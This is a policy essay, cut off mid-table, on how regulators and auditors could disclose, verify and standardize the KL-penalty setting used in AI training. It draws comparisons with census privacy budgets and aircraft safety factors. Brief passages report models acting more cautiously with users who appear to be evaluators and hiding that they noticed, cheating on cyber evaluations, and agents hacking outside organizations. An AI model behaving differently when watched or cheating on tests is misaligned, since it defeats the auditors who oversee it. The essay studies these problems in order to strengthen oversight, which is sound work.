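The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ("GPAI" stands for general-purpose AI.) It also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes the EU's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, as saying the requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies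 on December 6 and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

The dispute could affect how much developers must document, although none of the reported topics is a training setting. The Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Developers choose β before release, so under a broad reading of the exemption, they might not have to document how they trained a model that only their own staff use.

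### Safety margins and catastrophic risks

In the *Code of Practice* chapter on models with systemic risk (Zacherl's online edition, 2025), the "safety margin" concerns how much risk a company accepts and is not a training setting. Companies that sign the Code define measurable levels of dangerous ability and explain how they will use these levels to decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin allows for tests that understate a model's abilities, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around.

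Suppose a company decides that a model is too dangerous to release if it can complete more than half of a set of cyberattack tasks. The company thinks its tests could underestimate a model's ability by 10 percentage points and that better tools could later add another 5. With a margin of 15 points, it would hold back any model that scored above 35 percent. The margin doesn't change the reward or how far training follows it, so the company could use either the margin or a strong KL penalty without the other.

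CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that companies set their own limits on how much risk to accept. But they have to set these limits in advance, which makes it harder to relax them just before a release.

The caution level could still appear in the Model Report that a company sends to the AI Office before release. The AI Office receives the full text unless national security law requires redactions. The report must describe the training method in general terms, as well as every safety measure and its limitations. A developer would therefore have to describe the KL penalty and its limits if it considers the penalty a safety measure, but could leave it out if it considers the penalty ordinary engineering. Flattery may not count as a systemic risk, though the Code lists public mental health among the risks that companies should consider.

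California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), it requires certain developers to disclose how they manage risk, be more open about how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and report some safety incidents. The largest developers must publish a yearly account of their risk management, called a framework. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that the framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, and that developers may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security.

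Disclosures under the California law are public, unlike the EU documents, but they cover a narrower set of harms. A company might have to mention a KL penalty it relied on to prevent a catastrophe, but probably not one it used to limit flattery. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims.

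### A public list of judgment calls

Both laws leave developers a lot of freedom to decide which choices need explaining. Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office take over part of that decision by keeping a public list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make value judgments. Developers would explain what they chose at each point and why, but the Office wouldn't tell them what to choose.

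One of her examples comes from OpenAI's tests of whether its model GPT-6 Astra could carry out dangerous tasks. Astra sometimes refused, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes.

Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 50 and refuses 20. Its score is 50 percent if refusals count as successes, 30 percent if they count as failures, and 37.5 percent if they are left out. A company that adds safeguards when the score is above 40 percent would add them only if it counted refusals as successes, as OpenAI does. That rule makes the company less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it may also lead it to guard against one the model doesn't have. Martino Lena calls OpenAI's choice of rule defensible but objects that nothing in its system card distinguishes this choice from a technical one.

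A company could remove part of this problem by testing a version of the model that hasn't learned to refuse, which would show more directly what the model can do. Some doubt would remain because the two versions may differ in other ways, and someone would still have to decide which error to risk. Her other examples depend less on measurement. OpenAI released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor, and Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

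The proposal suits the caution level because a regulator can ask a company to explain its choice of β without knowing the right value. It would also let the AI Office compare companies and ask why one differs. But Martino Lena suggests organizing the list by the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a released model, and these don't include choosing a training objective, so the list would need a separate entry on how far training may follow the reward. Companies could also answer every entry with "we balanced safety and usefulness", so the AI Office would need to ask for specific facts and figures.

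### A disclosure form

The form below has fields for the technical details needed to interpret a setting and for the judgments behind that setting. The last column is filled in for DeepSeek-R1-Zero from the main account of its training in *DeepSeek-R1*. A dash means that this account omits the item, though the paper's supplement may include it.

| Field | What the developer should write | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
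|---|---|---|
| Setting | Each setting that limits training, with its value | β = 0.001, 10,400 steps, clip width – |
| Implementation | Estimator, placement, reward scale, treatment of tokens | K3 in the loss, equal weight on correctness and format, rewards rescaled within groups of 16 answers |
| Reference model | Which model, and when it changed | Replaced by the latest policy every 400 steps |
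| Measured KL | Distance from the starting model, with the prompts and method used | – |
| Alternatives tried | Other values and their results | – |
| Errors weighed | Harm from too little and too much caution, and which is worse | No reward model, because policies can exploit one; for β, – |
| Approver | Role, date and approved range | – |
| Later changes | What changed during or after the run, and why | Limit on answer length doubled to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200 |

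DeepSeek gives more detail than many developers, but most of it is technical. An outsider could partly recover the missing KL measurement by comparing the released model with the one it started from. Only DeepSeek can say which other values it tried and who approved the final value.

The implementation entry also leaves open whether R1-Zero's code calculated the penalty for whole answers or token by token. The paper's formula uses the probability of a whole answer, while the later formula for DeepSeek-V3.2 works token by token. If R1-Zero's code also worked token by token, the printed formula would mislead readers about the penalty's strength.

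With K3 in the loss, the pull toward the reference model is

β × (1 − u)

where u is the reference model's probability divided by the policy's. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and the policy makes each of them 1 percent more likely than the reference model does. For a single token, u is 0.99 and the pull is about 0.01 × β. For the whole answer, u is 0.99 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, which is close to zero, so the pull is almost β. Relative to the reward, the penalty is about 100 times as strong in the whole-answer version. A line of code in the disclosure would show which version DeepSeek used.

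The paper's account of a later model, DeepSeek-R1, comes closer to what belongs in the "errors weighed" field, because readers can see what DeepSeek traded away and could disagree. DeepSeek set the clip width ε to 10 in the first stage of that model's reinforcement learning, explaining that a lower value can hurt performance by discarding updates for many tokens, while a higher one may make training unstable. It also added a reward for answering in a single language, and accepted slightly worse performance because people find such answers easier to read.

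An entry for β can be just as short. For the earlier example in which the reference model flatters users in 20 percent of its answers, a developer could write:

> We compared β = 1 and β = 10, and chose 10. We think there is a 25 percent chance that the reward model favors flattery, and we consider an increase in flattery three times as bad as missing an equal reduction. If the reward model is right, our choice will reduce flattery by about 2 percentage points instead of 12.

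This would easily fit within the 200 words the Code recommends for explaining design choices. Someone who thinks an increase in flattery is no worse than a missed reduction could see exactly where they disagree.

### Deciding who sees what

Developers may object that their settings are trade secrets. Finding a good β can take many expensive training runs, and a competitor who knew the result could skip some of them. But a value found for one model can work badly for another, as it did with the Qwen3 models. A competitor would learn much more from the complete recipe, including the rewards and the code, but the public doesn't need all of that to judge whether the developer weighed the right harms.

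Regulators and auditors need more information, and the Commission's July regulation shows how they could see it without making it public. If the Commission plans to fine a company, the company may need to see evidence that contains someone else's secrets. The Commission can show the full documents to a few named outside lawyers and technical experts. They can't pass the documents on, and they have to report it if they join the company or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. The Commission can also require them to read some documents at its own offices. Developers could give auditors access on similar terms.

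Some details could help people misuse a model. β is of little use to an attacker, because it doesn't reveal which prompts will get past the safeguards. A list of the reward model's known errors is riskier. If the reward model misses harm in requests written as fiction, publishing that would encourage attackers to write theirs that way. The developer should report such a weakness to the regulator immediately and publish it once the model is fixed. The Code already lets companies remove details from public summaries if publishing them would weaken a safeguard.

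Settings can also change faster than anyone can update a document. If software adjusts β after every measurement, the developer can publish the adjustment rule and β's highest and lowest values, and keep the full log for auditors. If the log recorded one coefficient per step, a run as long as R1-Zero's would produce only 10,400 entries. A change in the reward or the reference model needs its own dated entry with a reason. For models with systemic risk, the Code requires an updated Model Report before release when a deliberate change, such as further training, undermines the company's case that the risks are acceptable. The developer could update the disclosure form at the same time.

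The hardest objection to answer is that published numbers could mislead people. A reader could assume that a model with β = 0.04 had forty times as much protection as one with β = 0.001, or that β = 0 was reckless even for mathematics problems with checkable answers. If journalists ranked companies by β, a company could raise its rank by multiplying both β and its rewards by the same factor, which would leave the best policy unchanged. Publishing the implementation would let experts notice this, but most readers would still miss it. The public version should therefore start with how the setting affected the model's behavior, such as the share of flattering answers before and after training and at the nearest alternative value tried.

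These answers lead to three versions of the form:

| Field | Public | Regulator | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Methods used, and values where possible | All values and ranges | Configuration files |
| Implementation | Short explanation in plain language | Estimator, placement and reward scale | Source code |
| Reference model | Which model, and whether it changed | Full schedule | Saved copies |
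| Measured KL | Average, with an explanation | Results by topic | Data for repeating the measurement |
| Alternatives tried | Effects on behavior | All values and results | Training logs |
| Errors weighed | Complete, except for unfixed weaknesses | Complete | Supporting evidence and any dissent |
| Approver | Job title | Name and date | Signed approval |
| Later changes | Changes that affected behavior | All changes | Step-by-step log |

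The public should get nearly all of the "errors weighed" field, because it contains few technical secrets and explains a choice that affects the public. Auditors are responsible for checking whether the statements are true.

EU law already lets regulators get most of their version of the disclosure, but they have to ask for it. The public version would be voluntary in most cases. A developer who withholds an item should write "withheld" and give the reason, because readers can't tell whether a blank field means that the item is secret or that nobody measured it.

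## Auditing the level from outside the company

A completed disclosure form is only the developer's own account, and how much of it an outside auditor can check depends on the auditor's access. The auditor may see only the model's answers, or may also get the probabilities of those answers, the code and logs, and the computers needed to repeat part of the training.

### What the answers reveal

Anyone who can use a model can measure its behavior. Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 400 questions and finds flattery in 40 percent of the answers. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 35 to 45 percent, which is precise enough to compare the model with a limit or with its predecessor.

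An auditor who sees only the answers can't work out the KL coefficient, β, from the count. In the earlier flattery example, the reward model wrongly scored flattery one point above honesty, and training with β = 1 led to flattery in 40 percent of answers. Training with β = 0.1 would lead to the same percentage if the scores were only 0.1 points apart, and so would training with no KL penalty if the developer stopped at the right moment.

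If the auditor can question the reference model too, and finds flattery in 20 percent of its answers, the two counts give a minimum for the KL divergence:

0.4 × ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.10 nats

The true divergence can't be lower and could easily be a hundred times higher, because sorting answers into two groups can hide differences between the models but can't create any.

A model may also behave differently during an audit. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that leading models respond differently depending on who appears to be asking. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the team gave models the same tasks but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but users who appeared to work at AI companies got more cautious answers. Older models sometimes mentioned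 in their reasoning that they had recognized the person, but newer ones no longer do, which makes the problem harder to spot. An auditor should therefore ask at least some questions from an ordinary customer's account.

### Estimating the distance from probabilities

An auditor who has token probabilities from both models can estimate the KL divergence directly. The policy writes one answer to each of 100 prompts, and both models calculate the probability of each answer. If an answer's log-probability is −300 under the policy and −320 under the reference model, its log-ratio is 20 nats. The average log-ratio across the answers estimates the divergence. The policy has to write the answers, because answers from the reference model would give the divergence with the two models swapped.

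Suppose the average over 100 answers is 20 nats and the standard deviation is 15. The standard error is 15/√100 = 1.5 nats, so the 95 percent interval is 20 ± 1.96 × 1.5, or about 17 to 23 nats. Halving the interval's width would take 400 answers.

The interval allows for chance in drawing these prompts and answers, but it applies only to the same mix of prompts. Suppose the policy moved 15 nats on programming questions and 40 on medical ones, and the auditor used 80 programming prompts and 20 medical ones. The average is then 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 40 = 20 nats. A second auditor who used half programming and half medical prompts would expect 27.5 nats, well outside the first auditor's interval, although neither had made a mistake.

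Asking for many answers to a few prompts makes the estimate less reliable. In this example, the difference between the two topics accounts for 100 of the total variance of 225 (15²). With 10 prompts and 10 answers to each, the standard error would be √(100/10 + 125/100) = 3.4 nats, and the interval would widen to about 13 to 27. Rare topics are also easy to miss. If the policy moved a long way on only 1 percent of prompts, a random sample of 100 would have a 37 percent chance of containing none of those prompts.

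An experiment on a real model found large differences between topics. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, after replacing 0.135 percent of the text with other documents. They wanted to know whether a document leaves a detectable trace in the model, so they measured changes in the probability of existing texts, not KL divergence. Scientific papers held out of training became more probable by 0.042 nats per token, compared with 0.007 for held-out posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. About 90 percent of the inserted text came from scientific papers, which probably explains much of the gap.

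The auditor also needs the right reference model. The default download of OLMo 2 1B matches none of the four saved copies that Banaei and colleagues compared it with, so they had to load each copy by its exact label. An auditor who used the default download as the reference could measure the wrong distance. A developer can prevent this by recording each saved copy's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes.

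Rounding errors are a smaller problem. When the team ran the same model through two programs, the results for a document typically differed by 0.00023 nats per token, or 0.23 nats over 1,000 tokens. The differences nearly canceled out across many documents.

Even if auditors knew exactly how far the policy was from the reference model, they couldn't work out the penalty strength β from that alone, because a short run with a weak penalty can move the policy as far as a long run with a strong one.

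### Why a settings file is weak evidence

An auditor needs the code and the logs as well as the settings file to find out whether a penalty took effect, because a program can ignore a value in the file.

Banaei and colleagues found an example in October 2026. The Allen Institute's published file for OLMo 2 1B set one loss weight to 0.00001, but the version of the training program they used never passed this value to the loss function, which applied its default of 0.0001, ten times as large. The institute's saved copies don't record which version of the program produced them, so they don't show whether the original run had the same fault.

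This weight controls z-loss, a penalty on extreme raw outputs, rather than pessimism. A bug switched off a penalty of this kind in Trinity Large's training, and a similar fault could change a pessimism setting such as β.

An auditor can check whether the training program uses a setting by running it on the same batch of data with two different values and comparing the losses, which takes little compute. If the losses are identical, the program isn't using the setting. For β, the auditor should use a policy that has already moved away from the reference model, because at the start of training the KL divergence is zero and β has no effect on the loss.

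When the penalty is part of the loss, an auditor can also use the logs to check β. If the file gives β = 0.01 and the log shows a divergence of 5 nats, the penalty should add 0.05 to the loss. If it adds only 0.005, the program used β = 0.001. However, K1 in the loss would pass both tests without restraining the policy, because it adds the right amount to the loss but its gradient averages zero. The auditor therefore also has to read the code or repeat some of the training.

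The OLMo 2 replication also shows how much an outside audit depends on whether logs survive and who can see them. The institute's log is public for the stage in which the model imitates sample answers, so Banaei and colleagues could see that the original run added up the loss over tokens, while their version of the software averaged it by default. The institute's logged settings for reinforcement learning aren't public. Its experiment names include learning rates of 0.0000007 and 0.0000009, but its published commands use 0.0000005. The team followed the commands and couldn't check which rate the institute had used.

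In their own reinforcement learning, they used β = 0.01 and trained in two stages. They measured the penalty in each stage from a frozen copy of the model that started that stage, so the penalty in the second stage did not include how far the policy had moved in the first.

### Repeating part of the training

An auditor who can rerun a short stretch of training can see directly what a setting does. The stretch should start late in the run, because even a correct penalty has only a weak effect while the model is close to the reference model, and an earlier test could easily miss it.

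Suppose the auditor takes a saved copy 20 nats from the reference model and trains it for 100 more steps, once with the original β and once with ten times that value. The first version ends at 21 nats and the second at 13. If each measurement uses 100 answers with a standard deviation of 15 nats, the difference has a standard error of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 nats. The 8-nat gap is strong evidence that β had an effect, but a gap of less than about 4 nats could be chance. The auditor should also run the original setting twice, because identical settings can produce different results.

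A useful variation is to give every answer the same reward and turn off every penalty except the KL penalty. Only that penalty should then steadily move the policy. If the penalty works, the policy drifts back toward the reference model. With K1 in the loss, the policy should not steadily return, and with K3 subtracted from the reward, it may move further away.

These tests need much less computation than a full run. Each reinforcement learning stage in the OLMo 2 replication lasted 2,604 steps on 16 processors, so 100 steps would be about 4 percent of one stage. For the largest models, though, the auditor would probably have to use the company's computers. A short rerun also can't show how the finished model would have turned out with a different β, because small differences can build up over thousands of steps.

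### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Leading American AI companies have promised to bring in outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, the heads of six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

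The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit.

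The auditor's task is to monitor "model safety", and the White House statement emphasizes controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. β isn't on this list. Under the accord, companies are also asked to monitor alignment during training. A company could therefore include its KL penalty among the controls the auditor checks, but it could also leave the penalty out and still keep its promise.

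The companies are to "hire" the auditor, which suggests each will choose and pay its own, though the parts of the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post don't mention payment. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The auditor will report to the independent board committee, so the committee would be a better choice than management to hire the auditor. But the hiring deadline is a month before the committee's target date for meeting, so management may choose the auditor before then.

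The accord also leaves open who may perform the audits. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't specify what qualifications auditors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and would gain from stricter rules about who can perform them, but the objection is sound. An auditor who helped design a company's KL penalty, for example, shouldn't judge whether it worked. Trust in auditors is also a political question. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.

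On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish what they find. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. An engineer can explain in minutes why β changed halfway through a run, but the files may not include the reason. Chiodo also warns that auditors who share an office with the staff make friends there and find it harder to criticize them. One way to reduce this risk is to give auditors full access to the engineers but have them work elsewhere and change the team regularly.

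Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could remove proprietary information from the published findings, though it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. A company might well consider β proprietary, but the auditor could withhold its value and still publish whether the penalty worked and how it affected behavior.

### Whether companies claim anything precise enough to check

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that the discussion of audits is moving faster than the science. Cotra contributed to the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. She argues that companies' claims about the risk of people losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test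 may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the test.

She would rather have companies and outside investigators produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views instead of trusting the investigators' judgment. Competitors could copy methods that work, and it would be easier to see which evaluators are too friendly to the companies they examine.

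Her objection also applies to vague statements about caution. "We limited how far the model moved from an earlier version" would be true of almost any training run, so an auditor learns little by confirming it.

Developers can describe training settings much more precisely than they can describe the risk of losing control. Suppose a company states that β was 0.01, that the reference model never changed, and that the final model is 20 nats from it on a published set of prompts. An auditor with enough access could detect if any of these statements were false. University researchers found the fault in the OLMo 2 settings using only public files and code. An audit can also lead companies to make precise claims, because they would have to fill in something like the disclosure form before the auditor could start.

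This answers only part of the objection. Confirming that β was 0.01 doesn't show that 0.01 was cautious enough, and no auditor can settle that without judging which mistakes are worse. Here Cotra's proposal is better than a certificate that says "passed". If the auditor publishes the divergence for each topic and the rerun results, readers who weigh the mistakes differently can reach their own conclusions. The two approaches are compatible, and Cotra considers verification a valuable role for outsiders.

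### An audit in order

The procedure below starts with the company's claims, then checks the software, then measures the model. If a step fails, the auditor can't confirm a claim, but the model may still be safe. For example, a penalty that was accidentally switched off might have done no harm in a training run on mathematics problems with checkable answers, but the company would still need to correct its disclosure and check what the mistake had changed.

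The auditor should set the limits for failure in advance and allow for chance. If the company and the auditor each measure KL on 100 answers, and the standard deviation across answers is 15 nats, their averages can differ by about 4 nats by chance. With ten separate topics, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one comparison will fall outside its 95 percent range even if every claim is true. If only one topic falls outside its range, the auditor should therefore take a second, larger sample before recording a failure.

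| Step | What the auditor does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on terms | Lists conflicts of interest and fixes the scope in writing | The auditor helped design the training, or the company can narrow the scope later |
| 2. Collect the claims | Gets a completed disclosure form | A setting has no value, or a claim is too vague to be wrong |
| 3. Identify the models | Compares hashes of the reference and final models with the company's records | A hash doesn't match, or the company didn't keep the reference model |
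| 4. Trace the settings | Follows β from the file to the calculation, then changes it | The loss stays the same, or the code gives the penalty no average pull |
| 5. Read the logs | Recalculates the penalty and looks for changes during the run | The amounts don't match, or a change has no explanation |
| 6. Measure the distance | Estimates KL on new prompts, topic by topic | The result differs from the company's by more than chance allows, or exceeds the approved limit |
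| 7. Rerun a late stretch | Tries equal rewards, then a larger β | The policy doesn't move back toward the reference model, or the larger β has no measurable effect |
| 8. Test behavior | Has independent raters judge answers given to ordinary accounts | Flattery or another harm exceeds the approved limit, or helpfulness falls below it |
| 9. Question the people | Asks the engineers and the approver separately what they knew and decided | Nobody approved the level before training, or the approver didn't know about an important test result |
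| 10. Publish | Reports the methods, evidence and anything left out of the scope | The company removes a finding because it is unfavorable |

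## Setting a common standard

An auditor can check whether a company stayed within its own limits, but those limits may be much looser than a competitor's. Under a common standard, every developer would have to meet the same requirement, which could be a fixed number, a result or a procedure.

### A number, a result or a procedure

| Kind of standard | Example | How a developer would show compliance | How a developer could game it |
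|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | β of at least 0.05 | Settings file, code and logs | Multiply the rewards, or put the penalty where it has no effect |
| Required result | The model exploits loopholes in at most 2 percent of agreed tests | An outside tester runs tasks the developer hasn't seen | Train on similar tasks, or submit many versions until one passes |
| Required procedure | Try several values, record the reasons, get approval | Dated records and interviews | Try values that hardly differ, or write the reasons afterward |

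A standard that sets a fixed number is the easiest to check, but β is a poor choice for that number because its effect depends on the reward scale and the code. A limit on measured KL divergence would be harder to evade, but it could allow a harmful change and block a useful one.

Requiring a result leaves the method to the developer, which makes sense when many developers are replacing the KL penalty with other safeguards. But the result is hard to prove. If models may exploit loopholes on at most 2 percent of tasks and the test allows no failures, the tester needs 149 tasks to bring a 2 percent model's chance of passing just under 5 percent (0.98^149). A model that exploits loopholes on only 1 percent of tasks would then pass just 22 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 tasks that allows up to 12 failures is much fairer, because the 1 percent model passes about 79 percent of the time and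 the 2 percent model about 4 percent.

Repeated attempts would weaken either test. A model that exploits loopholes 3 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of passing the 149-task test, but a developer who submits 50 equally bad versions has about a 42 percent chance that at least one passes. The standard would therefore have to limit attempts. It would also have to require a minimum level of helpfulness, since a model that refuses every task exploits no loopholes.

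Models can also cheat during the test itself. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. Testers therefore have to read what the model did as well as count its successes. Agreed methods are only beginning to appear. A network of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in the same month, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, calls the science of measuring AI safety "relatively immature".

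A required procedure avoids the need to agree on a number or a test. The safety cases that OpenAI wants for every frontier training run are one example. But an engineer could meet a rule to "test a range" by trying β = 0.050, 0.051 and 0.052, so the rule would have to set a minimum spread, perhaps a factor of ten between the highest and lowest values.

Companies' written safety commitments have been discouraging. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether the companies had kept them. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54 percent, three times the median, so the companies could do much better using existing practices.

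Outside evaluators working within the company could check a procedure more easily than those who see only the paperwork. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends giving independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees and having them publish detailed reports at least quarterly. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns that outside assessments could become "a checkbox exercise" without measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to fix what the evaluators find. Her warning applies equally to choosing β, because a developer could complete every step and then keep the value it originally wanted.

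### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about one person in it. A program adds random noise, and a number called epsilon (ε) sets how much privacy people lose. For any two datasets that differ only in one person's record, and for any possible result,

probability of the result with one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability with the other

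A smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. Suppose a survey asks whether people have cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. People who cheated then say yes 75 percent of the time, and people who didn't say yes 25 percent of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. A reader who started with even odds that someone had cheated could be at most 75 percent sure after seeing that person's answer. If the survey asks twice, with new coin flips, ε doubles to 2.2 and the reader could be 90 percent sure.

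The US Census Bureau adopted the method for 2020 after finding that its older methods had left people identifiable. Its researchers reconstructed individual records from the 2010 census tables, matched them with commercial data and correctly identified about 52 million people. A committee of senior officials chose ε for the new census. The Bureau first published older census data with the noise added, so that users could see how much accuracy they would lose. The April 2021 version had a total ε of 12.2. Many users wanted more accurate figures, and that June the committee chose 19.61 for the data that states use to draw voting districts, made up of 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units.

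An ε of 19.61 lets the odds of a claim about a person change by a factor of up to about 330 million, so the formal worst-case guarantee is extremely weak. Real protection is probably much better, because the Bureau spread the total across many tables and areas, so no single table uses all of it. Some critics thought the value gave too little privacy, and others thought the noise damaged the data too much. They could debate the value because the Bureau had published it and explained how it was chosen.

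Apple began using differential privacy in 2016 to collect data such as which emojis people type, but did not publish ε. In 2017 Jun Tang, Aleksandra Korolova and colleagues worked out the value by examining the code and configuration files of Apple's Mac operating system. Each item sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, but the software allowed a total of up to 16 every day. At 16, someone who began the day with a one-in-a-million suspicion about a user could, in the worst case, end it about 90 percent sure. Apple objected that the researchers had simply added up the figures for different types of data.

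The researchers could recover the setting because the software ran on customers' own computers. A chatbot's training runs on the developer's computers, so outsiders have no comparable way to recover β.

Two years later, in *Differential Privacy in Practice: Expose Your Epsilons!*, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan interviewed people who used the method and found no consensus on how to choose ε. They proposed a public register where organizations would list and explain their ε values. The register would set no maximum, but organizations could learn from each other, and a company with an unusually weak setting would have to defend it in public.

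The US standards agency NIST didn't set a maximum ε either. Its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) explain how to judge a claim about privacy, beginning with what ε covers. An ε of 1 for everything a person ever does is a much stronger promise than an ε of 1 for each message. The guidelines also cover faulty software and poor security around the original data, either of which can make a low ε worthless. Differential privacy has had an exact mathematical definition since 2006, but there is still no agreed value of ε.

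### The 8/255 limit in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition settled on a common number, though for a less demanding purpose. They wanted to know whether an attacker could fool a program with changes too small for people to notice. Computers usually store the red, green and blue in each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. The common limit, 8/255, lets the attacker raise or lower each number by up to 8, about 3 percent of the full range.

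Aleksander Mądry and colleagues used this limit in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) for CIFAR-10, a popular collection of tiny pictures, and invited other researchers to attack their model under the same limit. The model correctly classified about 87 percent of ordinary images and 46 percent of those altered by a strong attack. Later researchers kept the limit to compare their results with earlier ones. In 2020 RobustBench, a public ranking of attack-resistant models, adopted it for one of its main leaderboards. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, RobustBench uses 4/255.

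Nobody derived the limit of 8 from a real harm. Mądry and colleagues treated small changes to every pixel as a rough stand-in for images that look alike, and left better measures of similarity to future work. In 2018 Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued that few real attackers face such a limit. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put stickers on the sign, which changes some pixels by far more than 8.

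The convention was still useful because it helped researchers expose bad claims. Also in 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine new defenses and found that seven worked mainly by making the attacker's calculations fail. They broke six of those completely and one partly. Comparing the defenses would have been much harder if each team had chosen its own limit. But a model can resist every change of up to 8/255 and still be easy to fool with a sticker, so meeting the limit is weak evidence that a car is safe.

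### The 1.5 factor in aircraft

Aircraft engineers use a standard safety factor to protect people. Under American rules for large passenger planes, which European rules largely match, engineers start with the limit load, the largest load they expect a structure to meet in service. They multiply it by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must carry for at least three seconds without failing. For example, when a large plane pulls up sharply, its wings must be able to support a limit load of at least 2.5 times the plane's weight, so the ultimate load is at least 3.75 times its weight.

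Manufacturers can test this by bending a wing until it breaks. In 2006 an Airbus A380 wing broke at about 1.45 times the limit load. Airbus had to strengthen the design and show that the new version would meet the requirement.

Aircraft designers' safety factor of 1.5 is partly an accident of history. Engineers often trace it to the aluminum alloys of the 1930s, which broke at roughly 1.5 times the stress that permanently bent them. NASA uses a factor of 1.4 for many metal spacecraft parts. The 1.5 factor is credible now because of decades of flights and because regulators refuse to certify a plane that doesn't meet it.

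The factor also works because it multiplies a load that each manufacturer calculates for its own plane. A small jet and an A380 can both use the factor of 1.5 even though their wings carry very different loads. Requiring the same β for every model would be more like requiring every plane to have wings of the same thickness.

AI developers could copy the aircraft rule more closely by applying a shared factor to a limit measured separately for each model. Suppose a developer estimates from tests with an independent judge that a model's quality peaks 30 nats from the reference model. Dividing by 1.5 gives a stopping point of 20 nats. Under the 2022 formula for how quality rises and then falls, stopping there keeps 98 percent of the improvement at the peak. If quality actually peaked at 15 nats, stopping at 20 would keep 99 percent of the peak improvement, compared with 92 percent at 30. This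 kind of margin would therefore give up little improvement if the formula held.

That condition is doubtful for a formula fitted to GPT-3 models. Average quality can also keep rising while the model becomes dangerous for a few users. A training run can go past its peak without anyone noticing, whereas an engineer who breaks a wing can see where it failed.

### What made the numbers workable

| Field | Stable unit | Known failure | Body with authority |
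|---|---|---|---|
| Census privacy | Yes, once the Bureau defined what ε covers | Someone identifies people from published tables | The Bureau, for its own data |
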